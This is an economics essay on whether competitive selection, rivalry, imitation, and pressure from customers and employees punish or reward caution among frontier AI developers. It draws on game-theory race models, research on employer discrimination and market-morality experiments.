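*Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* explains a related distinction in biology. When a gene exposes its carriers to independent risks, the losses average out over a large population, but they do not when a risk strikes many carriers at once. The same is true of a careless policy that many companies follow. An accident would reward caution most if it hit every careless developer and spared the cautious ones. This could happen if careless developers all used the same flawed method, or if a government shut down only the companies that had skipped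 a safety test.

### Rare disasters may come too late

Even if a careless developer's losses fall only on itself, they may come too late to help a cautious competitor. If careless developers each face a fixed yearly chance of ruin, the share that survives t years is (1 − chance)ᵗ.

| Yearly chance of ruin | Intact after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
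| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

At a 2% annual chance of ruin, about 90% of careless developers are intact after five years, and half are intact after 34. If careless developers grow by a factor of 1.30 a year and cautious ones by 1.25, an intact careless developer that started at the same size as a cautious one is 22% larger after five years. With factors of 3 and 2, it is more than seven times as large.

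The cautious developer's prospects depend on whether its rival fails while the cautious developer is still large enough to compete. If the rival grows by a factor of 1.30 a year and the cautious developer by 1.25, the cautious developer takes 56 years to shrink from half the market to a tenth. A single rival with a 2% yearly chance of ruin has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting that long, so the cautious developer has a reasonable prospect of outliving it. If the factors are 3 and 2, the same decline takes between five and six years, and the rival has almost a 90% chance of surviving it. In a fast-growing industry, the cautious developer can therefore become too small to compete before its rival fails, even if caution is the better policy for long-run survival.

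A cautious developer's odds are worse against several careless rivals, because it has to outlast the luckiest of them. With a 2% chance of an accident each year, a careless developer has a 36% chance of being intact after fifty years. If there are five and their accidents are independent, the chance that at least one is intact is about 90%. New careless companies may also replace those that fail, just as profit maximisers keep entering Dutta and Radner's model.

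Careless developers' annual chance of ruin may rise as AI becomes more capable, which would ruin them sooner. But if that chance starts at 1% and doubles every year, reaching 16% in the fifth year, 72% of them would still avoid ruin through the end of that year.

Careless developers may also look safe in the meantime. If five developers each run a 2% yearly risk of ruin, there is a 60% chance that none will be ruined in five years. Alchian expected managers to copy what has visibly worked, and in that case they would see careless companies that had grown quickly and never had a disaster.

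Insurance could make developers pay for some of their risk before an accident happens. A 2% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss is an expected cost of $2 billion a year. If developers had to insure against that loss, and insurers could tell careless developers from cautious ones, a careless developer would pay at least $2 billion more every year, even in years without an accident. This would work only for losses that the developer would otherwise have to pay for and that an insurer could afford to cover, which excludes a catastrophe that left no market.

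## What changes when there are only a few rivals

In an industry of thousands of firms, one firm's policy hardly affects any particular competitor. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, so when one of them pauses, its rivals pick up much of the business it gives up. The pause lowers its profit and raises theirs, and its market share depends on both.

### Harming a rival more than oneself

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that Friedman's version of the selection argument can fail when firms have market power. A firm that can move the price can give up some profit in a way that costs its rivals more. Doing so makes it less likely to survive than before, but more likely to survive than they are. Schaffer called this behaviour "spiteful".

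Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If each makes 33.3 units, the price is 33.3 and each earns about 1,111. Neither can earn more by changing its own output. If firm 1 raises its output to 50, the price falls to 16.7. Firm 1 then earns 833, a quarter less than before, and firm 2 earns 556, half as much as before. If a firm's chance of surviving the year were its profit divided by 1,200, firm 1's chance would fall from 93% to 69%, and firm 2's from 93% to 46%.

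If q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs, firm 1's lead in profit is

(100 − q₁ − q₂) × (q₁ − q₂) = (100q₁ − q₁²) − (100q₂ − q₂²).

Firm 1 controls only the first bracket, which is largest when q₁ is 50. A firm that wants the biggest possible lead therefore makes 50 units whatever its rival does. If both firms do this, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything.

The conflict between absolute and relative profit almost disappears in a large industry. With 100 firms facing the same demand, each profit maximiser produces 0.99 units and the price is 0.99. The price would fall to zero if each firm produced 1 unit, so there is very little profit left for a spiteful firm to destroy.

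### Copying the most profitable firm

Firms can reach the same result without wanting to harm each other. In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997), each firm copies whichever firm did best in the last period and occasionally tries something at random. In the long run, all firms produce the competitive output, at which the price equals the cost of making one more unit.

In the two-firm example, suppose firm 1 tries producing 34 units instead of 33.3. Its profit slips from 1,111.1 to 1,110.7, but firm 2's falls to 1,088.9. Firm 2 sees that firm 1 did better and copies it, and both then earn 1,088. Further experiments lead them to produce 50 units each, at which point neither makes any profit. The firms go wrong because they compare their profits with each other's. If they compared them with their own past profits, they would see that both are doing worse.

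No firm closes in this model, so the industry changes because firms adapt. This still moves the industry in the same direction as selection on relative profit would.

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2007), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, found that the theory is fragile. If one firm has slightly lower fixed costs than the others, it may remain the most profitable even after a bad decision. The others, unaware of its cost advantage, then copy the decision. In theory, the industry could then spend time at any level of output.

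In an experiment, the behaviour proved more robust than the theory. Apesteguia and colleagues had 45 students play in groups of three for 60 rounds, without telling them how their choices determined their earnings. After each round, the students saw what the others in their group had chosen and earned. In about half of the groups, one student received a hidden bonus that stood in for lower fixed costs. With or without the bonus, the most common choice was the competitive output of 40 units. Average output was about 34 units, compared with 30 for ordinary profit maximisers, and profits were about 40% lower than theirs would have been.

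Earlier experiments cited by Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that information about rivals causes much of this. Participants settled near the profit-maximising output when they knew only enough to work out their own best choice, and competed harder when they could also see how their rivals were doing. AI developers can see each other's benchmark scores within hours of a release. Copying may do less damage if firms judge a policy by its average results over many periods, since they may then notice that everyone earned more when output was low. In some models with long memories, firms learn to restrict output together without any agreement.

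*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper 2001) extended Vega-Redondo's result to other kinds of competition, including contests in which firms spend money to win a prize. AI development is more like such a contest than like a choice of output. Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined spending. Profit maximisers would spend $25 billion each. Developers that copied whichever had the higher expected profit would end up spending $50 billion each, which uses up the whole value of the market.

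### What restraint costs when rivals gain from it

Restraint is the opposite of spite, because it helps rivals more than it costs the firm. If firm 1 cuts its output from 33.3 to 25 and firm 2 keeps its output the same, the price rises to 41.7. Firm 1 then earns 1,042, 6% less than before, and firm 2 earns 1,389, 25% more.

Firm 1 still passes Alchian's test easily. But suppose both firms start with capital of 5,000 and reinvest all their profit. If firm 1 keeps growing by 20.8% a year and firm 2 by 27.8%, firm 1's share of the market will fall from half to a tenth in about 39 years. The same decline would have taken about 190 years if firm 2 had gained nothing from firm 1's restraint. Under selection on relative profit, a restrained firm therefore loses market share much faster than one would expect from its own accounts.

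How much a pause helps rivals depends on how many customers switch to them. A developer that delays a new model but keeps selling its old ones may lose few customers, in which case its rivals gain little.

A large developer could also use safety measures in the way Schaffer describes. If a safety rule costs it $1 billion a year but takes a bigger share of each smaller rival's profits, the rule lowers its profit and improves its position relative to theirs. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, mention critics who warn that government action to slow AI could mainly protect incumbents. A developer's support for such a rule is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a cost that fell on it alone.

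### Commitments that change what rivals do

So far firm 2 has kept its output at 33.3 whatever firm 1 did. But if it knows in advance that firm 1 will make 50 units, its most profitable response is to make only 25. The price is then 25, and firm 1 earns 1,250, more than the 1,111 it earned when it was free to maximise profit.

Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in 1987 that owners can make such a commitment by paying their managers partly for sales. In this example, a known bonus of 25 per unit sold would lead firm 1's manager to make 50 units. But firm 2's owners can do the same. If both sets of owners choose their bonuses to maximise their own profit, each pays 20 per unit, and each firm makes 40 units and earns only 800.

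Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel generalised the point in 2007. They found that in almost every strategic situation, a player gains from caring at least slightly about something other than its real payoff, because this changes how its opponents act. Selection by payoff then fails to eliminate such players, provided their opponents can tell what they care about. This is a serious objection to Friedman, but it does not show that caring about safety is profitable in this way.

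In the output example, if firm 1 commits to making 25 units, firm 2 responds by raising its output to 37.5. Firm 1 then earns 938, even less than the 1,042 it would have earned if firm 2 had not reacted.

Restraint can raise a firm's profit when rivals respond with restraint of their own, as they often do when firms compete on price. Suppose each of two firms sells 100 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price, again at no cost. Profit maximisers charge 33.3 and earn 2,222 each. If firm 1 commits to charging 35.7, firm 2 raises its price to 33.9. Firm 1 then earns 2,232, but firm 2 earns 2,302 because it benefits from firm 1's higher price and has hardly raised its own. Firm 1 is safer from bankruptcy than before, but its share of the two firms' combined profit has fallen.

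A commitment to pause could therefore raise a developer's profit only if its rivals would slow down in response. They would have to know about the pause and expect it to last, so a pause that is secret, or that everyone expects the developer to abandon within weeks, would not slow them down. If rivals would instead speed up to win its customers, the developer loses more profit the more firmly they believe in the pause. A pledge to pause only if others do, which is a different policy, avoids some of this loss.

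### Whether rivals would slow down too

Rivals might slow down if they fear the same disaster. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms that can each advance at any speed from 0, a pause, to 1, which is racing. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between the two. When the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. Until then, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns

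exp(αA − βB),

so α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's.

In the simplest version, disasters happen at a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. The result depends on two thresholds.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace in the equilibria that Fudenberg and Koh focus on, in which firms respond only to current capabilities.
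- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is stable and constant racing is not.

A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety gains 1 − g in speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is worthwhile for them only if this exceeds the rate of disaster. But if a firm's rival will race anyway, the rival's progress hurts the firm whether or not it slows down, so slowing down reduces its profit growth by the full (1 − g)α.

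Suppose g is 0.5, α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, with time in years. A year of racing then raises a firm's profit by about 49% and lowers its rival's by 18%. When the disaster rate is between the two thresholds, 10% and 20% a year, both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

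It also matters which firm holds back. When the firms do settle into a safe pace, only the leader holds back, while the follower races until it has caught up. The leader gives up its lead in exchange for a safer market. A follower achieves less by slowing down, because the leader has less reason to wait for a rival that is catching up slowly.

Hidden progress makes a safe pace harder to sustain. If firms see each other's models only on release, one of them can build a lead in secret before the other reacts. With the same figures and a discount rate of 25%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that firms facing a disaster rate of 15% a year can sustain the safe pace if they discover each other's progress within about four years. At 11%, they have to discover it within about eight months. Above the upper threshold, they can sustain the safe pace however long discovery takes.

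All this assumes the firms agree about the danger. A firm that puts the rate at 5% will race no matter what its rival does. If a more worried rival holds back, what happens to it again depends on selection.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that firms race to deploy first however large the possible catastrophe. A catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike, so it cancels out when a firm compares deploying first with letting its rival do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does not cancel out, because a leader that pauses reduces the danger until its rival catches up. Whether the risk of catastrophe restrains firms therefore depends largely on how long one developer's pause would delay the most dangerous systems.

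*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries, which choose between racing and a moratorium. A country that races and wins avoids catastrophe 85% of the time. The best choice depends on W, the share of the prize that the loser misses. Suppose two countries are evenly matched, a country that races has a 73% chance of beating one that pauses, and a catastrophe is worth nothing to either. Whatever the other does, each country does better to pause if W is below about 0.21 and to race if W is above 0.47. In between, each does best by matching the other's choice.

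### Races that the fastest team wins

Formal study of AI races began with models in which developers compete to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. If the AI is unsafe, the result is a disaster and every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 1, losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster.

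Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. These effects balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if μ is at least en. The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1.

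| Teams | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A higher μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more to who wins and cutting corners matters less. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in all these cases, although Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions when each team knows only its own capability.

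Information makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that openness about capabilities helps firms hold back. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their safety level only once, so a team that knows where it stands can use that knowledge only to judge how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting their speed, so each can respond if it sees the other speed up. Frontier developers release models repeatedly, which is more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, unless they think one particular model will settle the contest.

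### How unsafe development spreads

Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose the best policy for themselves, but selection does not require this. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 developers who copy policies that earn higher payoffs. The developers race in pairs through a number of rounds. Safe developers lose 1 from their payoff each round. Unsafe developers avoid this loss and move 1.5 times as fast, but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their payoff. Conditionally safe developers start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. Each pair divides benefits of 4 per round, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they tie.

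A developer is more likely to copy another's policy if that policy has a much higher payoff. If the payoff is 20 higher per round, for example, the developer copies the policy 88% of the time when it compares the two.

In a race of 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 per round, so the other payoffs barely matter. The table below shows roughly what the developer in each row earns per round, in units of 100.

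| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 × (1 − p) | 0.75 × (1 − p) |

Developers are better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 0.5 is more than 0.75 × (1 − p), which means a p above 33%. But safe conduct tends to spread only if it pays better in an evenly mixed population. For that, 0.5 + 0 has to exceed 2.25 × (1 − p), which means a p above 78%. If unsafe developers are s times as fast, the two thresholds are

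1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

When the risk is between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though the developers would all do better if everyone were safe. With five teams in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe team is enough to beat all the others. Starting safe and then copying the rival does not help in a short race, because an early lead decides who wins the prize.

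These are enormous risks. Others would still copy a developer with a three-in-four chance of losing everything. The lower threshold is also based only on the developers' payoffs, so a 20% risk of a serious accident would count as acceptable no matter how many other people the accident harmed.

In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the regular benefits matter more. If nobody ever detects unsafe work, Han and colleagues' formulas imply that conditionally safe developers displace unsafe ones when p is above 25%, while always-safe developers do so only when p is above 64%. The threshold is lower for conditionally safe developers because an unsafe rival can exploit them for only one round. Safe conduct is better for developers as a group only when p is above 50%, so between 25% and 50% they become more cautious than is good for them as a group.

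*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who played a short version of this game in pairs, for nine rounds on average. An unsafe choice earned a player more and moved them 1.5 steps instead of 1, but unsafe choices also gave the winner a chance of losing everything. That chance rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

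Neither preregistered prediction was confirmed. Participants in the 60% and 90% groups behaved much alike, and general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In unplanned analyses, participants were more likely to act unsafely if their opponent had just done so. The effect in the paper's title is less certain. Being behind predicted unsafe choices with a p-value of 0.048 in one full analysis and 0.113 in the other.

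If people tend to copy their opponent's last move, a visible pause might encourage rivals to hold back. But Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their analysis does not establish cause and effect. The participants were also individuals playing a short game, with no shareholders or customers to answer to.

### A single prize, a fixed speed gain and no investors

The wide gap between Han and colleagues' two thresholds depends on the winner taking the whole prize. It would disappear if the two developers shared the prize in proportion to their speeds, or if each one's chance of winning were proportional to its speed. A safe developer would then earn 0.6 against an unsafe rival instead of 0, and an unsafe one would earn 0.9 × (1 − p) against a safe rival instead of 1.5 × (1 − p). Safe conduct would spread when p is above 33%, which is also when it is better for everyone.

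Armstrong and colleagues' results are just as sensitive. With two teams, a μ of 1 and no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster is 50% if losing is as bad as a disaster, but zero if the loser keeps half the value of winning.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the contest for first place matters when developers also share the risk of catastrophe. In his illustrative model, three racing labs pass through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, and a common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months. If full speed would bring a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing. If full speed would bring a 25% chance, it accounts for 44%. Each lab races harder when there are more of them. If every lab published its findings at once, so that none could get ahead, they would slow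 to the pace they would have agreed on. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 does not slow the race in this model, because it audits safety without limiting speed.

Several frontier developers sell competing models, and none has taken the whole market. This is closer to a shared prize, which favours the milder results. People who expect AI to start improving itself rapidly may think the next few years will be different and a small lead will become permanent. The single-prize models fit that scenario better than they fit today's market. Han and colleagues themselves point out that reaching very advanced AI may take several races rather than one.

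Han and colleagues also assume that a safe developer gets nothing even if its unsafe rival wins and then suffers a setback. If the safe developer could then finish the race and collect the prize, safe conduct would spread at risks above about 54% instead of 78%.

The speed gain of 1.5 is arbitrary, and pausing may slow a developer much less than that implies. A developer that loses six weeks a year gives its rival a speed advantage of about 1.13. The thresholds are then about 12% and 71%, so shortening the delay lowers the first a great deal and the second very little. If any lead wins the whole prize, even a short delay is ruinous. If the prize were shared, both thresholds would be 12%. The speed advantage also doesn't have to be constant. Han and colleagues acknowledge that detected unsafe behaviour could lengthen the race, and a developer that spends months repairing the damage from an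 accident may not have gained any speed.

None of the models by Armstrong, Han or Fudenberg and their colleagues includes investors. A developer with patient backers can lose one race and enter the next, so losing hurts it less and it has less reason to cut safety. But investors can also turn a shared market into a contest for a single prize. Take the two firms that earned 1,042 and 1,389 after one of them held back. If investors divided $100 billion between the firms in proportion to profit, the restrained firm would get $43 billion. If they backed only the leader, the restrained firm would get nothing, even though holding back had reduced its profit by only 6%.

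## When customers and employees pay for caution

A developer's profit already reflects any extra money customers pay for caution and any wages employees give up to work for a careful company. Suppose a safety policy costs a developer $10 per customer. If each customer pays $6 more and employees accept wages that are lower by $3 per customer, profit falls by only $1 per customer. If the higher payments and lower wages came to $12 per customer, the policy would raise profit by $2, and selection would favour the cautious developer even in Friedman's version of the argument.

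Economists have studied firms that give up profit for another aim, and the most closely studied are employers who discriminate. The comparison with caution is only about what such an aim costs a firm.

### Employers who paid for a prejudice

Gary Becker set out the theory in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). An employer who dislikes hiring women behaves as if each woman cost him more than her wage. In the version used by Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (1998), in *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination*, he maximises

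U = profit − d × F/M,

where F and M are the numbers of women and men he employs and d is the strength of his prejudice. If d is above zero, he hires fewer women than would be most profitable.

Suppose men and women are equally productive, but men earn $50,000 a year and women earn $40,000. An employer who hires 100 men instead of 100 women out of prejudice pays an extra $1 million a year in wages. If competitors who hire women have driven the price down to their own costs, he makes a loss and must eventually close. If he has little competition and would otherwise earn $3 million a year, he can go on discriminating and still earn $2 million.

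Becker did not think that markets always eliminate discrimination. According to Hellerstein and colleagues, his argument that discrimination disappears under perfect competition requires enough unprejudiced potential employers. If competition is imperfect but new firms can enter, one unprejudiced entrant is enough, provided its returns do not fall as it grows. If nobody can enter, an unprejudiced buyer may still take over a firm that discriminates and change its hiring.

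An owner who enjoys employing men is less likely to sell his firm than one who dislikes employing women. Suppose a firm earns $9 million a year and would earn $10 million under an owner with no preference. An owner who resents the few women he still employs might value the firm at only $8.5 million a year, so he would sell. An owner who gets $1.5 million worth of satisfaction a year from employing men values it at $10.5 million and would refuse. The founder of an AI company who takes pride in its caution is more like the owner who refuses.

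Hellerstein and colleagues tested the theory by matching workers' census answers to records of 3,089 US manufacturing plants in 1989. If employers could hire women for less than their work was worth, plants with more women should have been more profitable. This was clearly true only of plants that produced a large share of their industry's output. In the quarter of plants with the largest shares, a workforce with 10 percentage points more women was associated with a profit rate about 1.6 points higher. In the quarter with the smallest shares, the difference was about 0.2 points and statistically insignificant. It seems only employers with market power could afford to discriminate.

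The market did them little harm. Among 605 plants in the top quarter that kept the same owner from 1990 to 1995, those with more women did not grow significantly faster. Plants with fewer women were not significantly more likely to change owners either. Hellerstein and colleagues kept both conclusions in the version published in 2002.

Five years is a short period, and the estimates are imprecise. With the most detailed controls for industry, they are consistent with anything from 4.6 points less growth in shipments over the five years to 3.9 points more for a plant whose share of women workers was 10 points higher. But Winter's mechanism, in which firms grow by reinvesting their profits, predicts a much larger effect. Capital averaged about 47% of a year's shipments in the full sample, so extra profit of 1.6% of sales was worth about 3.4% of capital a year. A plant that reinvested all of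 it would have grown about 18% more over five years. The owners probably spent the money or invested it elsewhere.

Prejudice seems to have hurt new firms more. Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, followed 29,935 Austrian firms that opened between 1978 and 2003. They treated an unusually low share of women for the industry as a sign of prejudice. The quarter of firms with the lowest shares closed about 18 months sooner than firms with a median share, a large difference given a median survival time of 6.25 years. Firms with the highest shares lasted no longer than those in the middle.

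Surviving firms that had started with very few women hired more of them over time. In the version published in 2014, Weber and Zulehner report that prejudiced firms closed faster in more competitive industries.

A low share of women is an imperfect sign of prejudice. The average new firm had 11 employees, so a fair employer could easily hire mostly men by chance. The link between a low share of women and closure was stronger among larger firms, where chance matters less, which supports the paper's interpretation. But an employer who overlooks good female applicants may also run the business badly in other ways, and without data on profits, the paper can't measure what the prejudice itself cost.

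The American and Austrian results are compatible, since a plant with market power has profits to cover the cost of prejudice and a start-up usually doesn't. An established frontier developer is more like the American plants, at least if its products earn a good margin. A start-up that hoped to pause and still reach the frontier would be more like the Austrian firms.

An aim can also persist in an industry even if every firm that pursues it fails sooner as a result. In Weber and Zulehner's model, prejudiced employers keep opening new firms because they don't know what their prejudice will cost them. New cautious developers could replace failed ones in the same way, but few can raise enough money to develop frontier AI.

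### Whether competition lowers everyone's standards

Becker's employers paid for their prejudice, while their competitors saved money by hiring fairly. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) considers the opposite case, in which competitors save money by behaving badly. He assumes that business owners want to behave ethically but spend less on it when their income falls, as they do with most things they buy.

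One of his examples is child labour. A firm that hires children because they are cheaper can lower its prices. Its competitors then earn less, so they become less willing to pay adult wages, even if they are in no danger of closing. Competition also spreads bribery when bribes lower a firm's costs by letting it escape taxes or tariffs.

Shleifer's example of accounting tricks is closer to the situation AI developers face. During the technology bubble, companies that exaggerated their earnings could raise money more cheaply than honest ones, and some young companies needed that money to survive. An AI developer could get a similar advantage by assuring investors that its safety policy would never cost them anything.

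Shleifer thinks moral persuasion works best on organisations with money to spare, such as Nike or a university with a large endowment. He is optimistic about the long run because competition makes societies richer, and richer people will pay more for ethical behaviour. This would help a cautious developer only if it were still at the frontier by then.

In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) dispute the idea that competition itself lowers standards. Suppose a developer with 100 customers refuses to add a dangerous feature, and its product is worth $1 less to each of them as a result. If competition is weak, the refusal might drive away 5 customers who each bring in $20 of profit. If competition is strong, the refusal might drive away 25, but competition will already have reduced the profit on each customer to $4, so the refusal costs the developer $100 in both cases.

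The two amounts match because a firm that sets its price freely charges a smaller margin when its customers are readier to leave. The strength of competition therefore has no effect on standards, which depend on how much people care. If customers want higher standards too, a firm raises its standard a until

(αₒ + αᵥ + αᵢ + α꜀) × W′(a) = γ′(a).

Here W′ is the benefit to society of a slightly higher standard, per unit sold, and γ′ is what it costs the firm. The four α's are the weights that the owner, the workers, the investors and the customers put on that benefit. The firm in the example adopts the $10 safety policy if these groups together value it at $10 or more. If customers would prefer a lower standard, their weight drops out, and whatever they would pay to avoid the policy counts as an extra cost.

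Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer mainly about what owners want. Shleifer assumes that owners care less about ethics as they become poorer, while Dewatripont and Tirole assume that owners put the same value on a given amount of good however poor they are.

Their result fails if firms cannot adjust their prices. With fixed prices, stronger competition lowers standards if customers want them lower and raises them if customers want them higher. The result can also fail if firms differ in their scruples and none can run at a loss. The most scrupulous firm may want to charge less than its costs to keep customers away from less scrupulous rivals, but it cannot afford to. If customers prefer low standards and competition is intense enough, every firm ends up with the standard the least scrupulous owner would choose.

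Even then, the concerns of workers and investors raise standards. If people will work for less at a careful company, any firm can lower its wage bill by being careful, even if its owner cares only about money. On this account, caution that depends on a founder's conscience is much more vulnerable to competition than caution that employees demand.

Dewatripont and Tirole cite a 2005 study of American hospitals by Arnould and colleagues as evidence that owners' scruples can weaken. Non-profit hospitals that faced more competition from for-profit ones gave more weight to financial results when deciding how much to pay managers and whether to replace them. Donors noticed and reduced the donations that had supported the hospitals' aims other than profit.

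### Laboratory markets

Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested in 2013 whether people care less about harm to others when they trade. Participants could take money and let a mouse be killed, or refuse the money and save it. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 124 people made this choice alone, and 46% would let the mouse die for €10 or less. Another 72 people bargained in pairs, with a seller who held the mouse and a buyer who offered a share of €20. Of the sellers, 72% were willing to let the mouse die.

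The largest market had seven buyers and nine sellers, according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013). About 76% of sellers there were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less, and the price of a mouse's life fell sharply as trading went on.

Some people refused in every setting. *Markets Tempt*, a personal web page, quotes the paper as finding that 22% of traders in pairs and 24% of those in the larger market never traded. Among people deciding alone, 27% would not let the mouse die even for €50. The market therefore seems to have mainly affected people who would have refused €10 but accepted a larger sum.

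A critique also called *Morals and Markets*, published in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, objects that the experiment changed several things at once. For instance, people who decided alone chose once, while traders bargained repeatedly. Someone who has a 10% chance of giving in each round has a 41% chance of giving in at least once in five rounds, even if trading has no effect on her values.

A seller who refused to trade saved her mouse, because nobody else could sell it. An AI developer that withholds a model cannot stop a rival from releasing a similar one, so it has an excuse the sellers did not have. The experiment cannot show how many of the sellers who refused would still have refused if someone else could have sold their mouse.

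Falk and Szech's buyers also could not choose a harmless product. Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao gave buyers that choice in an experiment published in 2015. Sellers could offer a cheap product that harmed a third person or a more expensive one that did not. Many buyers paid more for the harmless product, and they generally kept doing so when sellers faced more competition. Participants in China chose it less often than participants in Switzerland, so the premium for responsible behaviour may depend on where a company sells.

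Participants in these experiments knew exactly what harm each choice would do. Customers of an AI developer usually cannot tell how much, if at all, a pause would reduce the risk of an accident. They may also be spending their employer's money, and their managers may expect them to buy the best model.

### Recruits who choose the careful company

In a November 2026 essay quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes one way that employees reward caution. He writes that many of the company's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, X. He asks candidates who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

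This is adaptation, since the other companies change their behaviour without anyone losing their place at the frontier. It resembles Vega-Redondo's model, in which firms copy whoever is doing best, except that here they copy a more responsible practice. Copying also removes Anthropic's recruiting advantage, so the company would need another practice to attract the next group of candidates.

Competitors should copy a practice only if it costs them less than losing recruits would. Suppose a developer loses $200 million a year because ten researchers choose a more careful rival. It would pay $20 million for a testing programme that won them back, but it would not accept a pause that cost $2 billion. Amodei's account is therefore a reason to expect cheap safety practices to spread, but it provides little evidence about whether a costly pause would.

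thezvi worries that candidates may mention X because they want to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which could give other companies a false idea of what recruits want. Amodei also has an interest in presenting the company's strategy as a success. Without knowing which practices he means, outsiders cannot check what they cost or whether recruits were the reason that others adopted them.

Competitors may also copy a promise more readily than they carry out the hard parts of it. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. thezvi reports that the developers have let evaluators in but are not giving them everything promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

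Employees can also pay for caution by accepting lower wages, but this would cover only a small part of a costly pause. If 5,000 employees each gave up $100,000 a year, their company would save $500 million, which is less than three days of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. Employees probably have more influence through their choice of employer, because a developer that loses its best researchers may be unable to replace them at any wage. They can also use this influence against a pause, especially if they own shares that would lose value.

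Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". thezvi objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages its competitors to do the same. He adds that a company can set an example from second place too, as Amodei admits. If so, a cautious developer that fell slightly behind because of a pause could still attract recruits and influence its rivals.

### What customers and governments reward

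Amodei says that customers "sometimes" influence competitors in the same way, a weaker claim than the one he makes about recruits. Customers' influence also depends on what they mean by safety. A business has good reason to pay for a model that doesn't leak its data or delete its files, because it would bear the loss itself. It has much less reason to pay for a pause that mainly protects other people and delays a better model.

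Suppose a pause would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion accident by one in a thousand. The pause is worth $1 billion to the public, but a customer who would bear a millionth of the loss gains only $1,000 from it. If a rival's newer model is worth more than that to the customer, the customer has a financial reason to switch.

Strong sales by a careful developer are poor evidence that customers will pay for restraint, because they may be paying for reliability or simply for the best model. A better test would compare two developers whose models were equally capable and reliable but who differed in their willingness to pause. If customers paid more for the more cautious developer's model, the price difference would show how much of the cost of a pause they might cover.

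Shleifer doubts that customers will pay for ethics soon enough. He points out that most shoppers care more about the price of a pair of shoes than about who made them. A company that refuses to hire children may close before public opinion turns in its favour.

Governments can reward or punish caution through what they buy. An agency that wants AI for work that a developer's safety rules forbid can give the contract to a less strict rival. Such an agency corresponds to the customers in Dewatripont and Tirole's model who prefer lower standards. Another agency might buy only from developers that meet strict safety requirements, and caution would then bring in revenue.

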